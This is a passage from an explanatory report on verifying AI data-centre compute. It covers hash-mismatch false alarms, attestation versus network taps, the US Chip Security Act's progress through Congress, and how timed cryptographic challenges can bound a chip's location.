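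False alarms are another difficulty. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, an online version of the working paper, argued that their rate limits what inspectors can prove, whoever runs the investigation. If ordinary faults sometimes cause hash mismatches, a violator can blame a fault too. Cankaya's answer is to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on increasingly thorough investigations. Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, and suggested monitoring all of them so that inspectors could match what left one with what entered another.

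Cankaya's argument is stronger for rival governments that want an agreement within a few years. The attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors are cheap, neither company intends to fix the physical ones, and both companies are from one of the countries most likely to be involved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) compatibly considers verification of data-centre AI possible within a few years, using simple, special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Neither proposal has had a full-scale trial, whereas TEEs already protect commercial services.

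The choice also depends on what inspectors need to know. Network taps can help establish how a cluster was used, but they don't count its GPUs or show how much an idle cluster could do. Attestation quickly provides a list of device identities, which inspectors could compare with the serial numbers they read while installing the taps. Neither finds a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya treats that problem as outside the scope of the system. Solving it depends more on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

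### Chip-location rules

The United States may soon require some tracking of exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by July the bill was set to become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

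The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from the same day that the House bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the Commerce Department could choose from about four kinds of safeguard, including location signals and audits at the customer's site, and would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knows the date could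 bring the chips back for the visit or hide others.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option, meaning statements by the company rather than reports signed by a chip. If the department accepted such statements, the law would add little to a seller's own claim.

The same article reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the tracking. NVIDIA didn't put this in writing or respond to the magazine. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let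 American companies export more chips, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and smuggling.

Location signals work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a new challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip no more than 150 × *t* km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

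The chip has to sign the challenge quickly for this to be useful. A TDX attestation on Google Cloud takes about 50 milliseconds. If a reply took that long and the inspectors couldn't tell how much of it was signing time, they could only place the machine within 7,500 km of the server. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a computer near the server can then answer instead.

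For a capacity claim, a location signal would mainly help detect relayed challenges. If the company with 1,024 H100s in Singapore forwarded some of the challenges to rented GPUs in Europe, their replies would arrive too late. But the inspectors wouldn't notice GPUs in a secret building 50 km from the declared one, and the signal wouldn't show who owned the GPUs, how fast they were or whether they were available.

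The rules could be more useful for finding hidden chips if NVIDIA kept a complete list of the chips it exported and inspectors could see which ones had stopped responding. A chip might stop responding because it was smuggled, broken or put in storage, so someone would still have to check in person. The House committee's text also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so an agreement between the United States and China would need equivalent rules for chips that never leave either country.
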